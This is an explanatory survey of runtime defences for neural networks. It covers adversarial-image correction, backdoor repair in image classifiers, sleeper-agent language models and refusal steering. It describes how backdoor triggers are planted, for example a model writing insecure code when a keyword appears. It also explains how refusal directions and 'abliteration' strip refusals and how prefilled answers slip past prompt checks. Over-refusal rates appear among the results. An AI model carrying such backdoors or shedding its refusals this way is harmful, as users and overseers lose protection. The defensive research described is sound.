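With c = 1, for example, α is 0.5. If |z⊥|² = 0.64 and |z∥|² = 0.36, the length of the perpendicular part, |z⊥|, shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three layers. The squared distance falls from 1 to 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37. Adding layers or lowering c can't bring it below 0.36, because the parallel part of the perturbation looks like clean data.

Real layers are nonlinear and can amplify a perturbation. The general version of the theorem includes a factor for this amplification and a term that grows with the square of the perturbation's size. It applies only to sufficiently small perturbations and assumes that the true set of clean states is known. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose and present it as an explanation of how the method works. Unlike the smoothing certificate, the bound doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because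 even a small remaining error could move a state across a class boundary.

Another of their results explains why correction should help. A classifier's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer. If a linear classifier has a randomly placed boundary and the clean data lie in an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, the margin without correction is, on average, at most √(r/d) times the margin with it. If clean CIFAR-10 images occupied 100 of the 3,072 dimensions, this ratio would be at most 0.18, so an attacker would typically need a perturbation more than five times as large to fool the corrected classifier. The attacker would also have to aim the perturbation along the subspace, because the correction removes any part of it that lies outside.

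The number of dimensions is hard to choose. Chen and colleagues replaced the autoencoder for the image with a flat subspace whose dimension they could vary, and tested it on CIFAR-100. A subspace with too few dimensions left out real features of the images and reduced accuracy even on clean ones, while one with too many contained most of the perturbation, so the gain in robustness shrank. They found the same pattern on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

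### Results against oblivious attacks

The main tests used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The attacker had full access to the classifier but knew nothing about the correction, so these were oblivious attacks. Chen and colleagues used one set of autoencoders for five CIFAR-10 networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives accuracy without and with correction for the smallest network and a wider one, WRN-28-8. The attacker could change each image by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in ℓ2 or 12 in ℓ1.

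| Test | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, adversarially trained | WRN-28-8, ordinary | WRN-28-8, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.71% → 92.81% | 82.39% → 87.51% | 95.41% → 92.63% | 85.09% → 87.66% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0% → 63.89% | 48.72% → 66.61% | 0% → 75.39% | 48.13% → 64.44% |
| ℓ2 attack | 0% → 82.1% | 58.8% → 79.88% | 0% → 86.71% | 54.38% → 77.08% |
| ℓ1 attack | 0% → 75.75% | 9.86% → 42.85% | 0% → 84.5% | 5.38% → 41.78% |

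On these figures, correction looks much better than retraining. An ordinary ResNet-18 with correction withstands 63.89% of ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 48.72% for an adversarially trained one without correction. It also loses less accuracy on clean images, 1.9 points compared with 12.3.

However, the table's results under ℓ1 attack are suspicious. The corrected ordinary ResNet-18 scores 75.75% and the corrected adversarially trained one only 42.85%, although the ordinary network had no robustness of its own. An ordinary network is probably so easy to fool that the attack succeeds with a perturbation that only just changes the label, and such a perturbation is easy to undo. An attack on a more robust network would have to alter the features that determine the class, which are harder to restore.

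The results for adversarially trained networks have a further problem. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image if its attack fails or the network had already misclassified the image. If Chen and colleagues kept this setting, the ℓ∞ test of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 altered only the images that the attack caused the network to misclassify. These made up about a third of the test set (82.39% accuracy before the attack minus 48.72% after it). The corrected network would have received the other two thirds unaltered.

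This default can make a defence look effective when it adds no robustness. Croce and colleagues showed this with SODEF, a defence that adds a stabilising layer near the end of a TRADES network. When they used AutoAttack to perturb images against the plain network and then tested the defended one on those images, SODEF appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.9% to 60.9%. They then used an attack that perturbed every image as strongly as it could, and the defended network scored 52.2%, slightly worse than the plain one.

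On harder datasets, correction did less well even against oblivious attacks. On CIFAR-100, it raised an ordinary WRN-28-10 network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 0.04% to 11.43%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by almost four points. The adversarially trained version scored 24.97% under attack without correction and 30.81% with it. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of modelling 100 classes with a single autoencoder. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a smaller ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, correction raised an ordinary EfficientNet-b0's accuracy from 0.21% to 46.08%, about twice the 22.56% that its adversarially trained counterpart achieved without correction.

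### Results against adaptive attacks

Croce and colleagues tested the 2021 version of closed-loop control against adaptive attacks, as one of nine defences that run extra computation on each image. Its designers had argued that adaptive attacks would be infeasible because an attacker would have to force the corrections to zero, and because the gradients through the optimisation would be too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues rejected both arguments, since a correction can be far from zero and still leave the wrong label in place, and an attacker can use approximate gradients.

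They trained an ordinary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and limited the attacker to ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, the setting in which the 2021 paper reported its best result, 50% robust accuracy. Under the original oblivious attack, they measured 34.5% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the unprotected network. Robust accuracy fell to 9.5% when the same attack used approximate gradients through the correction, and to 5.6% under a stronger attack.

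This test doesn't settle how the 2022 version would perform. Croce and colleagues used flat subspaces instead of autoencoders, had to guess some undocumented settings, attacked the older solver and didn't try the method on an adversarially trained network. The journal version of the 2022 paper came out that October, eight months after the evaluation, and doesn't cite it. Chen and colleagues defend the oblivious setting used in their main tests as general, and say an earlier competition on adversarial defences also used it.

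The other eight defences did little better. Several use the classifier's hidden activations to clean the image. AID-purifier, for instance, trains a detector to recognise perturbed images from those activations, then adjusts the image until the detector classifies it as clean. The table shows six of the nine defences. The perturbation limit was 8/255 except in the first row, and running time is relative to the same network without the defence.

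| Defence | What it changes | Running time | Robust accuracy reported | Robust accuracy in the new test | Same network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control, 2021 (limit 2/255) | Hidden states | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| SODEF | Hidden state near the output | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| AID-purifier | Image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purifier | Image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
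| Anti-adversary | Image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purifier that adds and removes noise | Image | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0% |

Five of the nine defences started from an adversarially trained network. None improved it, and four made it worse. The anti-adversary method shows how a defence can score well without making the network more robust. It alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen, so it cannot correct a wrong label. The reported gain arose because high confidence everywhere interferes with attacks that use changes in confidence to guide their search. Against an attack that used only the final label, the defended and undefended networks were equally robust.

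The noise-based purifier kept the largest gain, from 0% to 33.7%, but adversarial training does much better on the same task. On photographs of house numbers, AID-purifier raised a weak network's robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, while Croce and colleagues got more than 40% from standard adversarial training, with no extra computation per image.

### What remains of the advantage over retraining

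For an image classifier whose attackers may learn how it works, the evidence favours retraining. In the evaluation by Croce and colleagues, extra computation at runtime never made an adversarially trained network more robust and always slowed classification. An adversarially trained network is also easier to evaluate, because it has no runtime optimisation that could make standard attacks fail even when the network isn't robust. It is weak against unfamiliar perturbations, but runtime correction has been shown to remedy this only against attackers who don't know about the correction.

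Correction may still be useful against accidental disturbances, which don't adapt to the defence. Chen and colleagues tested this on blurred photographs from PASCAL VOC, where one picture can show several kinds of object. They measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Network | Clean images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.794 → 0.772 | 0.566 → 0.597 |
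| EfficientNet-b1 | 0.810 → 0.785 | 0.580 → 0.634 |
| EfficientNet-b2 | 0.796 → 0.786 | 0.602 → 0.630 |

The correction improves accuracy on blurred images but reduces it on clean ones. As a rough estimate from these numbers, correcting every image raises overall accuracy only if the share of blurred images exceeds a threshold of 26% to 42%, depending on the network. An operator might get better results by correcting only images with a high reconstruction error.

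Correction can also be added to a finished network when retraining isn't an option, and the same autoencoders worked with five different CIFAR-10 classifiers. An owner who can't afford adversarial training, or can't accept its loss of accuracy on clean images, could add correction to an ordinary network. The added protection would last only as long as attackers didn't know about it or didn't bother to adapt.

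Later defences have made modest progress against adaptive attacks. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) describes a method that ranks neurons by their importance to each class and uses the ranking at test time, without further training. The paper reports average robustness gains of 2.6% on CIFAR-10, 4.9% on CIFAR-100 and 2.8% on ImageNet. Under strong adaptive attacks, the method beat earlier test-time defences by an average of 1.5%. It is also about four times as fast as they are, which makes the small gains easier to justify.

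Designers now often attack their own defences before publishing them. *ATAC* (2025) describes a correction for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The system makes altered copies of an image and applies the correction if the alterations shift the model's internal representation in similar enough directions. One of the paper's adaptive attacks deliberately triggers the correction and searches for an image that the system gets wrong as a result. A safeguard that only raises an alarm doesn't have this weakness, because it never changes the answer.

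Another approach is to make attacks slower. Croce and colleagues suggested that a defence's extra computation could become a strength if it forced the attacker to compute even more. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) applies this idea in a defence that processes each image along two paths. An adaptive attacker must attack both, and the designers can add more paths to slow the attack further. However, the operator must run the extra paths on every image, including harmless ones, while an attacker may need only one image that works.

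## Repairing backdoored models while they run

An attacker who can tamper with a network's training can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. A backdoor is behaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input. To plant one in an image classifier, the attacker typically adds the trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the training images and labels them all with a target class. The network learns to assign that class to images with the square, while also learning its ordinary task. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a traffic-sign classifier that labelled 97.24% of signs with a white square as "watch for children". It classified 96.29% of ordinary signs correctly, so an owner who tested it only on clean images would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

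Language models can have backdoors too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) calls such models sleeper agents, a term from earlier work at Anthropic. One example is a model that writes insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain word.

The usual remedy is retraining, in which the owner fine-tunes the network on clean data, removes suspicious neurons or trains the network to ignore the trigger. A company that bought a finished model may lack the data, time or permission to do this. Retraining can also fail, as when standard safety training did little to remove the planted behaviour from Anthropic's sleeper agents. A filter that rejects suspicious inputs avoids retraining, but it doesn't produce the correct output for the inputs it rejects, and a self-driving car still has to recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it.

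Backdoors are in one respect easier for an activation-level safeguard to handle than the perturbations that closed-loop control tries to remove. A backdoor's trigger often changes the hidden state in a similar way each time, while an attacker can compute a new perturbation for each image. A defender who learns the trigger's effect from a few examples can look for it in new inputs or try to reverse it.

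### AntidoteRT: detection in the neurons, correction in the image

Usman and colleagues built on Prophecy, the tool that extracts rules from neuron activations. Its original rules recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. AntidoteRT also uses the neurons' values. Before deployment, the developers prepare it as follows:

1. They run the network on a small labelled test set that includes some poisoned images, and record the neuron values in the last layer before the output.
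2. They group the images by the class the network chose and by whether that class was correct. A decision-tree algorithm then finds rules that separate the groups. For instance, a rule for signs wrongly labelled "watch for children" might be "neuron 3 is above 4.2 and neuron 7 is at most 0.5".
3. They find the rule for wrong answers that covers the most images and take its class as the attacker's target. They keep every rule for wrong answers in that class.
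4. For the images that match each rule, they compute how much each pixel influenced the network's answer. They average the results, subtract the same average for correctly classified images, and keep the pixels with the largest differences.

At runtime, AntidoteRT compares each new image's neuron values with the rules. If a rule matches, AntidoteRT sets the pixels stored for that rule to zero and runs the network again. It uses activations to detect the trigger, but its correction is a form of input sanitisation because it changes the image.

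The developers don't need to know the trigger, the target class or even whether the network has a backdoor, but they do need enough poisoned images with correct labels. Usman and colleagues assume that most errors in the test set come from the trigger because the network is accurate on clean images. But their CIFAR-10 network was only 82.24% accurate, so 980 clean images would produce about 174 errors, or 17 per class on average. Twenty poisoned images would add about 19 errors to the target class, which might not be enough to make it stand out.

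Masking a fixed set of pixels suits a trigger that is always in the same place. Usman and colleagues also tested an attack that gives the whole photograph a sunset look, which leaves no patch to mask, so they used the neuron rules to guess the correct label instead. They report higher detection and repair rates than those of two older defences, STRIP and Neural Cleanse.

### FIRE: subtracting the trigger from the hidden state

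*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) presents FIRE, a method that corrects the hidden state. It assumes that the attacker fully controls training. The defender has the trained network, about 100 clean images and access to the hidden states, but has no training data and can't change the weights or run a slow optimisation on each input. Most importantly, FIRE receives only inputs that a separate detector has already flagged, and it treats all of them as poisoned.

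The method relies on the hypothesis that, at some layer, the trigger shifts the hidden state by roughly the same vector whatever the image shows. A defender who had N images both with and without the trigger could estimate this vector by averaging the differences:

b = (1/N) Σ_i ( h(x_i with trigger) − h(x_i) ).

For example, suppose the trigger moves one image's hidden state from (1, 4) to (4, 3.5) and another's from (3, 2) to (6, 0.5). The differences are (3, −0.5) and (3, −1.5), and their average is b = (3, −1). If a third image with the trigger has the state (5, 0), subtracting b gives (2, 1), which the remaining layers then process.

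Ahlers and colleagues first tested the hypothesis with triggers they knew. They planted seven kinds of backdoor in each of three combinations of network and dataset, estimated b from 100 pairs of images, and subtracted it at each of five depths. They then measured the share of triggered images that the network classified correctly. At the best depth, this share was within one percentage point of the network's accuracy on clean images in 10 of the 21 cases.

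The best depth for subtraction depended on the attack. Almost any depth worked against a small patch. Against WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, subtraction on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network restored only 13.33% of labels at the first depth but 89.69% at the third. InputAware, whose trigger differs from image to image, was the hardest attack to undo. Only the deepest correction worked well against it, and on traffic signs it still fell 13.41 points short of clean accuracy.

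### Estimating the direction without knowing the trigger

In deployment, the defender has no pairs. FIRE therefore combines two rough estimates of the trigger's effect. One is the difference between the average hidden state of the flagged images, μ_flagged, and that of the clean reference images, μ_clean. The other compares each flagged image with a copy that has added blur and altered colours. Triggers tend to be more fragile than real features of an image, so such changes should weaken the trigger more than the rest. With μ_altered for the average state of these copies, the combined estimate is

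b = ½(μ_flagged − μ_clean) + ½(μ_flagged − μ_altered).

For each flagged image, FIRE updates the averages, subtracts b at the earliest layer and runs the rest of the network. If the label changes, FIRE returns the new label. Otherwise it tries the next layer, and if no correction changes the label, it returns the original label.

The estimate is poor at first. When only one flagged image has arrived, μ_flagged is that image's own state, and the formula gives a corrected state midway between μ_clean and the state of the altered copy. Half of the corrected state therefore has nothing to do with the image. As more flagged images arrive, their individual content averages out and the shared effect of the trigger remains.

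Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with two methods that clean the image. ZIP purifies it with a diffusion model, and ShrinkPad shrinks it and pads the edges to disrupt the trigger. The table gives the share of triggered images that received their true label, averaged here over the seven attacks. Its last row gives accuracy on clean images.

| Method | 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 18 layers, traffic signs | 34 layers, CIFAR-10 | Time per image |
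|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.8% | 8.4% | 2.6% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 58.7% | 40.7% | 57.6% | 3–5 ms |
| ZIP | 38.7% | 40.6% | 37.4% | 1.4–1.5 s |
| FIRE, first flagged image | 21.8% | 55.6% | 23.2% | 12–26 ms |
| FIRE, tenth flagged image | 72.8% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 12–26 ms |
| Subtraction with a known trigger, best depth | 88.3% | 87.5% | 89.8% | – |
| Clean images, no defence | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.9% | – |

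By the tenth flagged image, FIRE outperformed ZIP in all 21 cases and ShrinkPad in 19. It is also about a hundred times faster than ZIP on most of these networks, after a setup step of roughly a quarter of a second. A camera that takes ten pictures a second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one, which is enough for FIRE but not for ZIP.

For the first flagged image on CIFAR-10, however, the much simpler ShrinkPad did far better than FIRE. This matters for a car, which may encounter only one sign with a sticker. Ahlers and colleagues partly fixed this by using ShrinkPad's output as the altered copy in a version of FIRE that needs no clean images. Accuracy then starts at ShrinkPad's level and, for six of the seven attacks, rises as more images arrive.

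The FIRE paper gives the attack success rate only for undefended networks. It was between 89.67% and 100% except in one case, where the backdoor had not trained properly. The accuracy figures set an upper limit on attack success after correction, because an attack fails if the image gets its true label. For example, against the patch attack on the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, FIRE restored 86.22% of labels by the tenth image, so the attack could have succeeded at most 13.78% of the time.

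### How much depends on the detector

FIRE can't help with a poisoned image that the detector misses. Clean images that the detector flags by mistake distort the estimate of b. FIRE also applies its correction to these images, which causes an error whenever it changes a correct label.

Ahlers and colleagues used the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network to test how clean images among those flagged affect the estimate. Accuracy on the tenth poisoned image fell by an average of 1.22 points when 10% of the flagged images were clean, and by 4.25 points when 20% were. These figures don't include the harm to accuracy on the clean images.

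A real detector could produce a much worse mixture if triggers are rare. With one poisoned image in 1,000 and a 1% false positive rate, at least 90% of the images FIRE received would be clean.

The tested attacks were also not designed to evade the defense. An attacker who controls training could try to give the trigger a different effect on each image, or several effects at different layers. The weaker results against InputAware suggest that this could work. Ahlers and colleagues leave text models, and backdoors that need several corrections, for future work.

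### Ghost Hunt: steering sleeper agents

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported trying to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were motivated by the more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Most of these models come from individuals, any of whom could have added a backdoor at the same time.

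A user who downloads one of these models doesn't know the trigger, so Harabor and colleagues first tried a general probe direction, built from six questions in an Anthropic post about catching sleeper agents with simple probes. Steering the models along it worked no better than steering in random directions. This comparison is needed because any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a backdoor by disrupting the whole model. No single correction switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could instead filter it out of the prompt.

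Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A likely reason is that in a multiple-choice question the model only has to score the right option above the others, often in a single token. A written answer takes hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, so small errors can build up into nonsense. Evaluations of steering therefore need to include text that the model writes.

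### Why the image results look better

Part of the difference comes from what the defender knew about the backdoor. FIRE received a series of flagged images containing the trigger, while the general probe direction in *Ghost Hunt* came from questions unrelated to the backdoor. Within each experiment, more information about the trigger gave better results. On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, subtraction restored 21.8% of labels after one example, 72.8% after ten and 88.3% with a known trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, the direction built from the trigger did better than the general one.

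A probe direction can also detect an active backdoor reliably, but correcting the hidden state along it won't help if later layers don't use that direction to produce the bad behaviour. FIRE takes its direction from the trigger's measured effect on the hidden state and keeps a correction only if it changes the label.

Work on prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly obeys instructions in a document or web page, suggests that a fixed correction can work well in language models when the defender has suitable examples. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model followed the planted instruction, and subtracted the resulting direction from the hidden states of all retrieved text. In five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, attack success rates fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. But a defender against prompt injection can write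 as many example attacks as needed, whereas someone with a backdoored model may never see the trigger needed to produce such examples.

Text generation probably makes correction harder as well. A classifier gives one label after one forward pass, so accuracy captures any damage that affects its answer, but a language model has to stay coherent over a long reply. A correction of the wrong size could also have an unrelated effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Nobody has compared the two kinds of model under equal conditions, for instance by giving a backdoored language model a stream of flagged prompts like the one FIRE uses.

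Several researchers have tried to find a useful direction without the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and monitors activations along the directions that changed most. The method stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks, with false positives below 1.2%. It requires the original model, and because abliteration also changes the weights, a change alone would not show that a model had a backdoor. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) reports effective steering against several attacks with no extra models or datasets. Its method contrasts prompts with different proportions of harmless meaning, even when the backdoor affects both. This result is the most direct challenge to a pessimistic reading of *Ghost Hunt*.

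Recovering the trigger would also help. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes how backdoored models can leak text that closely matches their poisoned training examples. Qin, Hua and colleagues used model internals to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. A 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques tested on it could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

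## Steering a language model along a fixed direction

Making a language model refuse more harmful requests is easier than repairing a backdoored model, because there is no hidden trigger to find. Examples of refusals and helpful answers are easy to collect, and the model's hidden states for the two differ in a fairly consistent direction. Steering means shifting the hidden state along such a direction while the model runs. FIRE and CounterSteer do this to subtract an unwanted effect, but a developer can also use it to add a tendency, such as refusing.

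### The difference between two averages

*AlphaSteer* (2025) gives the usual definition of a steering vector for refusals. The developer runs the model on two sets of prompts, D_r, which it refuses, and D_c, which it answers. In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the developer records the state at the last token, which can reflect the whole prompt. The steering vector at that layer is

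r = (average h over D_r) − (average h over D_c).

To see why averaging helps, suppose that the hidden state for prompt i is h_i = m_i + s_i·v. Here m_i depends on the topic and wording, v is the contribution of refusing, and s_i is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Then

r = v + (average m over D_r − average m over D_c).

If the two sets cover similar topics, the part in brackets is small and r is close to v. If the refused prompts are mostly about weapons and the answered ones mostly about cooking, r also contains the difference between weapons and cooking, so adding r may change more than the model's willingness to answer.

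Developers can reduce this problem with matched pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) runs each prompt twice, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't, so most of the topic's effect cancels out. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) made 10,000 pairs by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful replies. They then took the direction along which the hidden states varied most. This direction is nearly the same as the difference between the two groups' averages when the groups are far apart compared with the variation within each group.

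*LangFIR* (2026) cites CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering a model into a chosen language, on which the difference of averages consistently did better than more complex methods. Hewitt, however, argues that vectors found by gradient descent, which adjusts the vector in small steps to improve the output, steer better and do less damage to the text.

### Adding the direction and removing it

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Two prompts that the model refuses produce the hidden states (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4). Two prompts that it answers produce (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, r = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3).

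The developer can add a multiple of this vector to a new hidden state, which gives h + αr, where α sets the strength. Or the developer can remove whatever part of the state already lies along r, which gives

h − r(r·h)/(r·r).

The dot product r·h multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, so r·r = 4·4 + 3·3 = 25. The table shows both operations with α = 0.5.

| Hidden state h | r·h | After addition | After removal |
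|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 15 | (5, 2.5) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | (−1, 5.5) | (−3, 4) |
| (1, 1) | 7 | (3, 2.5) | (−0.12, 0.16) |

Addition moves every state by (2, 1.5), whether or not the state needed correcting. Removal doesn't change (−3, 4), which has no component along r, but it can change ordinary states. The last row, the average state for answered prompts, has a dot product of 7 with r, and removal reduces this to zero, below its usual value. Clamping along an axis avoids this by changing only states that go past a limit.

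The steering strength is hard to choose. Lee and colleagues note that a weak addition may do nothing, while a strong one can make the text incoherent. They searched by hand for the strength and layers that worked.

Adding the same αr at every token has the same effect as adding αr to the layer's biases, so constant steering is equivalent to a small change in the weights. A similar equivalence holds for a program that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote to edit the weights of a small Qwen model, which made the model better at mathematics, partly by stopping it from repeating itself. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit pushed activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depended linearly on the current activations. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, replacing W with W + rsᵀ changes the result from Wx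 to Wx + (s·x)r. A developer could therefore build some steering into a model's weights before releasing it, but a linear edit of this kind can't reproduce steering that switches on only above a threshold.

### From truthfulness to refusal

Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023 to make a model's answers more truthful. The method trains a classifier on the model's activations and then pushes them at right angles to the classifier's boundary (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, 2026). In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts and identified a refusal direction, which can be used to make a model refuse or stop it from refusing. Anyone with access to a model's weights can therefore use this technique to weaken its refusals.

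A refusal direction extracted from one model may not work in another. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) extracted one from LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The direction worked in both English and Chinese, but it did not transfer reliably to Llama 3, which writes one token at a time. Shnaidman and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that steering along seemingly harmless directions can substantially increase compliance with harmful requests. A company that steers its model to be more cheerful, for example, should therefore retest its refusals.

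### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Adding a refusal vector to every hidden state makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small Qwen model that, with constant steering, wouldn't name two countries that use the euro. Their solution, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses one vector to decide whether to steer and another to do the steering. The condition vector c comes from harmful and harmless prompts, and the behaviour vector v comes from refusals and helpful replies. The system computes

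h′ = h + f·αv,

where f is 1 if the state meets the condition and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, it projects h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and the projection. This simplifies to

|c·h| / (|c||h|),

which is the length of the projection as a share of the length of h. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the share is 3/5 = 0.6. (The actual software also passes the projection through the tanh function, which makes the results more predictable.) Once a state meets the condition, the system steers every later token too.

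An automatic search chooses the layer to check, the threshold, and whether harmful prompts lie above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the system checked layer 7 and steered when the similarity was below 0.048. At that layer, the share of the hidden state along the "harmful" vector was lower for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. This can happen because the formula ignores the sign of c·h. The result shows that a vector's name is a poor guide to what a high score means.

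Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests in 45 categories, each paired with an ordinary instruction. They tested the system on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows refusal rates for three models before and after adding CAST, and for two other models whose makers had trained them to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
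|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, no steering | 88.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, no steering | 76.2% | 2.0% |

On these prompts, CAST brought weakly protected models to about the level of models that had been through extensive safety training. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and adding more example prompts soon stopped helping. However, this isn't a controlled comparison with retraining, because the models differ in many other ways, and Lee and colleagues point out that the makers of the Llama models may have used other definitions of harm. A fair test would compare a steered copy of a model with a retrained copy of the same model.

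The test was also fairly easy for the detector. The harmful prompts came from the same 45 categories as the examples, the harmless ones came from the same collection of everyday instructions, and the main test included no jailbreaks. Even so, 75 of the 450 harmful prompts got past the safeguard in Hermes 2 Pro.

Several conditions can trigger the same refusal vector, so an operator can write a rule such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Reversing the comparison gives a rule such as "refuse anything that isn't about health". This restriction also worked on topics that Lee and colleagues hadn't used to build the vectors, such as gambling and financial advice. It worked best when the permitted topic was very different from the others; hate speech, for example, was easier to separate than legal opinions. Rules that added refusals on some topics sometimes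 interfered with rules that removed them on others.

### Varying the strength for each token

A threshold treats a borderline state in the same way as an obviously harmful one. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), which appeared in December 2025, replaces the on–off decision with a number g between 0 and 1 for every token at every steered layer. If T is any steering operation, DSAS computes

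h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h).

When T adds λr, this becomes h + gλr, so g scales the strength. In the two-number example, with r = (4, 3) and λ = 0.5, a token with g = 0.9 moves from (3, 1) to (4.8, 2.35), and one with g = 0.1 moves from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1.15).

A logistic regression, a simple kind of probe, calculates g at each layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on hidden states from 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones, and used another 32 non-toxic sentences to help set the steering direction. With so few examples and thousands of numbers in each hidden state, a classifier could separate the groups by chance, so they first reduced the states to their five main directions of variation. The added computation is small compared with that of a transformer layer.

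They tested DSAS by measuring the toxicity of text that three models wrote in response to a standard set of prompts. For each method, they chose the setting that reduced toxicity most without making the model more than 5% worse at predicting Wikipedia text or more than 3% worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The last two rows of results are for LinEAS, a steering method that trains its corrections at all layers together.

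| Method | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| Steering vector, constant strength | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| CAST | 11.46% | 14.07% | 11.13% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42% | 6.89% | 16.32% |
| Steering vector with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| LinEAS, constant strength | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |

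DSAS improved both steering methods on all three models. But conditional steering doesn't always beat constant steering. On Gemma, a vector applied at constant strength left much less toxicity than CAST did, perhaps because CAST's condition missed many toxic cases.

Another experiment shows why it helps not to steer ordinary text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content, and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With a constant steering vector, the model switched to a passage about programming, but with DSAS it continued the story, even though the maximum steering strength was twice as high.

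None of these tests involved an attacker, and the two limits on damage don't measure the quality of long answers. *Ghost Hunt* found that steering can ruin that quality without much effect on multiple-choice scores. DSAS also assumes that a flat boundary can separate unwanted hidden states from neutral ones. If it can't, g tends to stay near 0.5, and the method steers everything by a similar amount, much like constant steering.

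### Harm that begins after the prompt

A safeguard that reads only the prompt runs before the model has written any of its answer. The first words of an answer strongly influence the rest, so an answer that starts by refusing or agreeing to help will usually continue that way. Some interfaces let a user supply those first words, and a long answer can also drift into harmful detail that the prompt didn't clearly ask for. A check on the prompt alone may miss both problems.

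Retraining has a similar weakness. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. If those tokens don't begin a refusal, much of the protection is lost.

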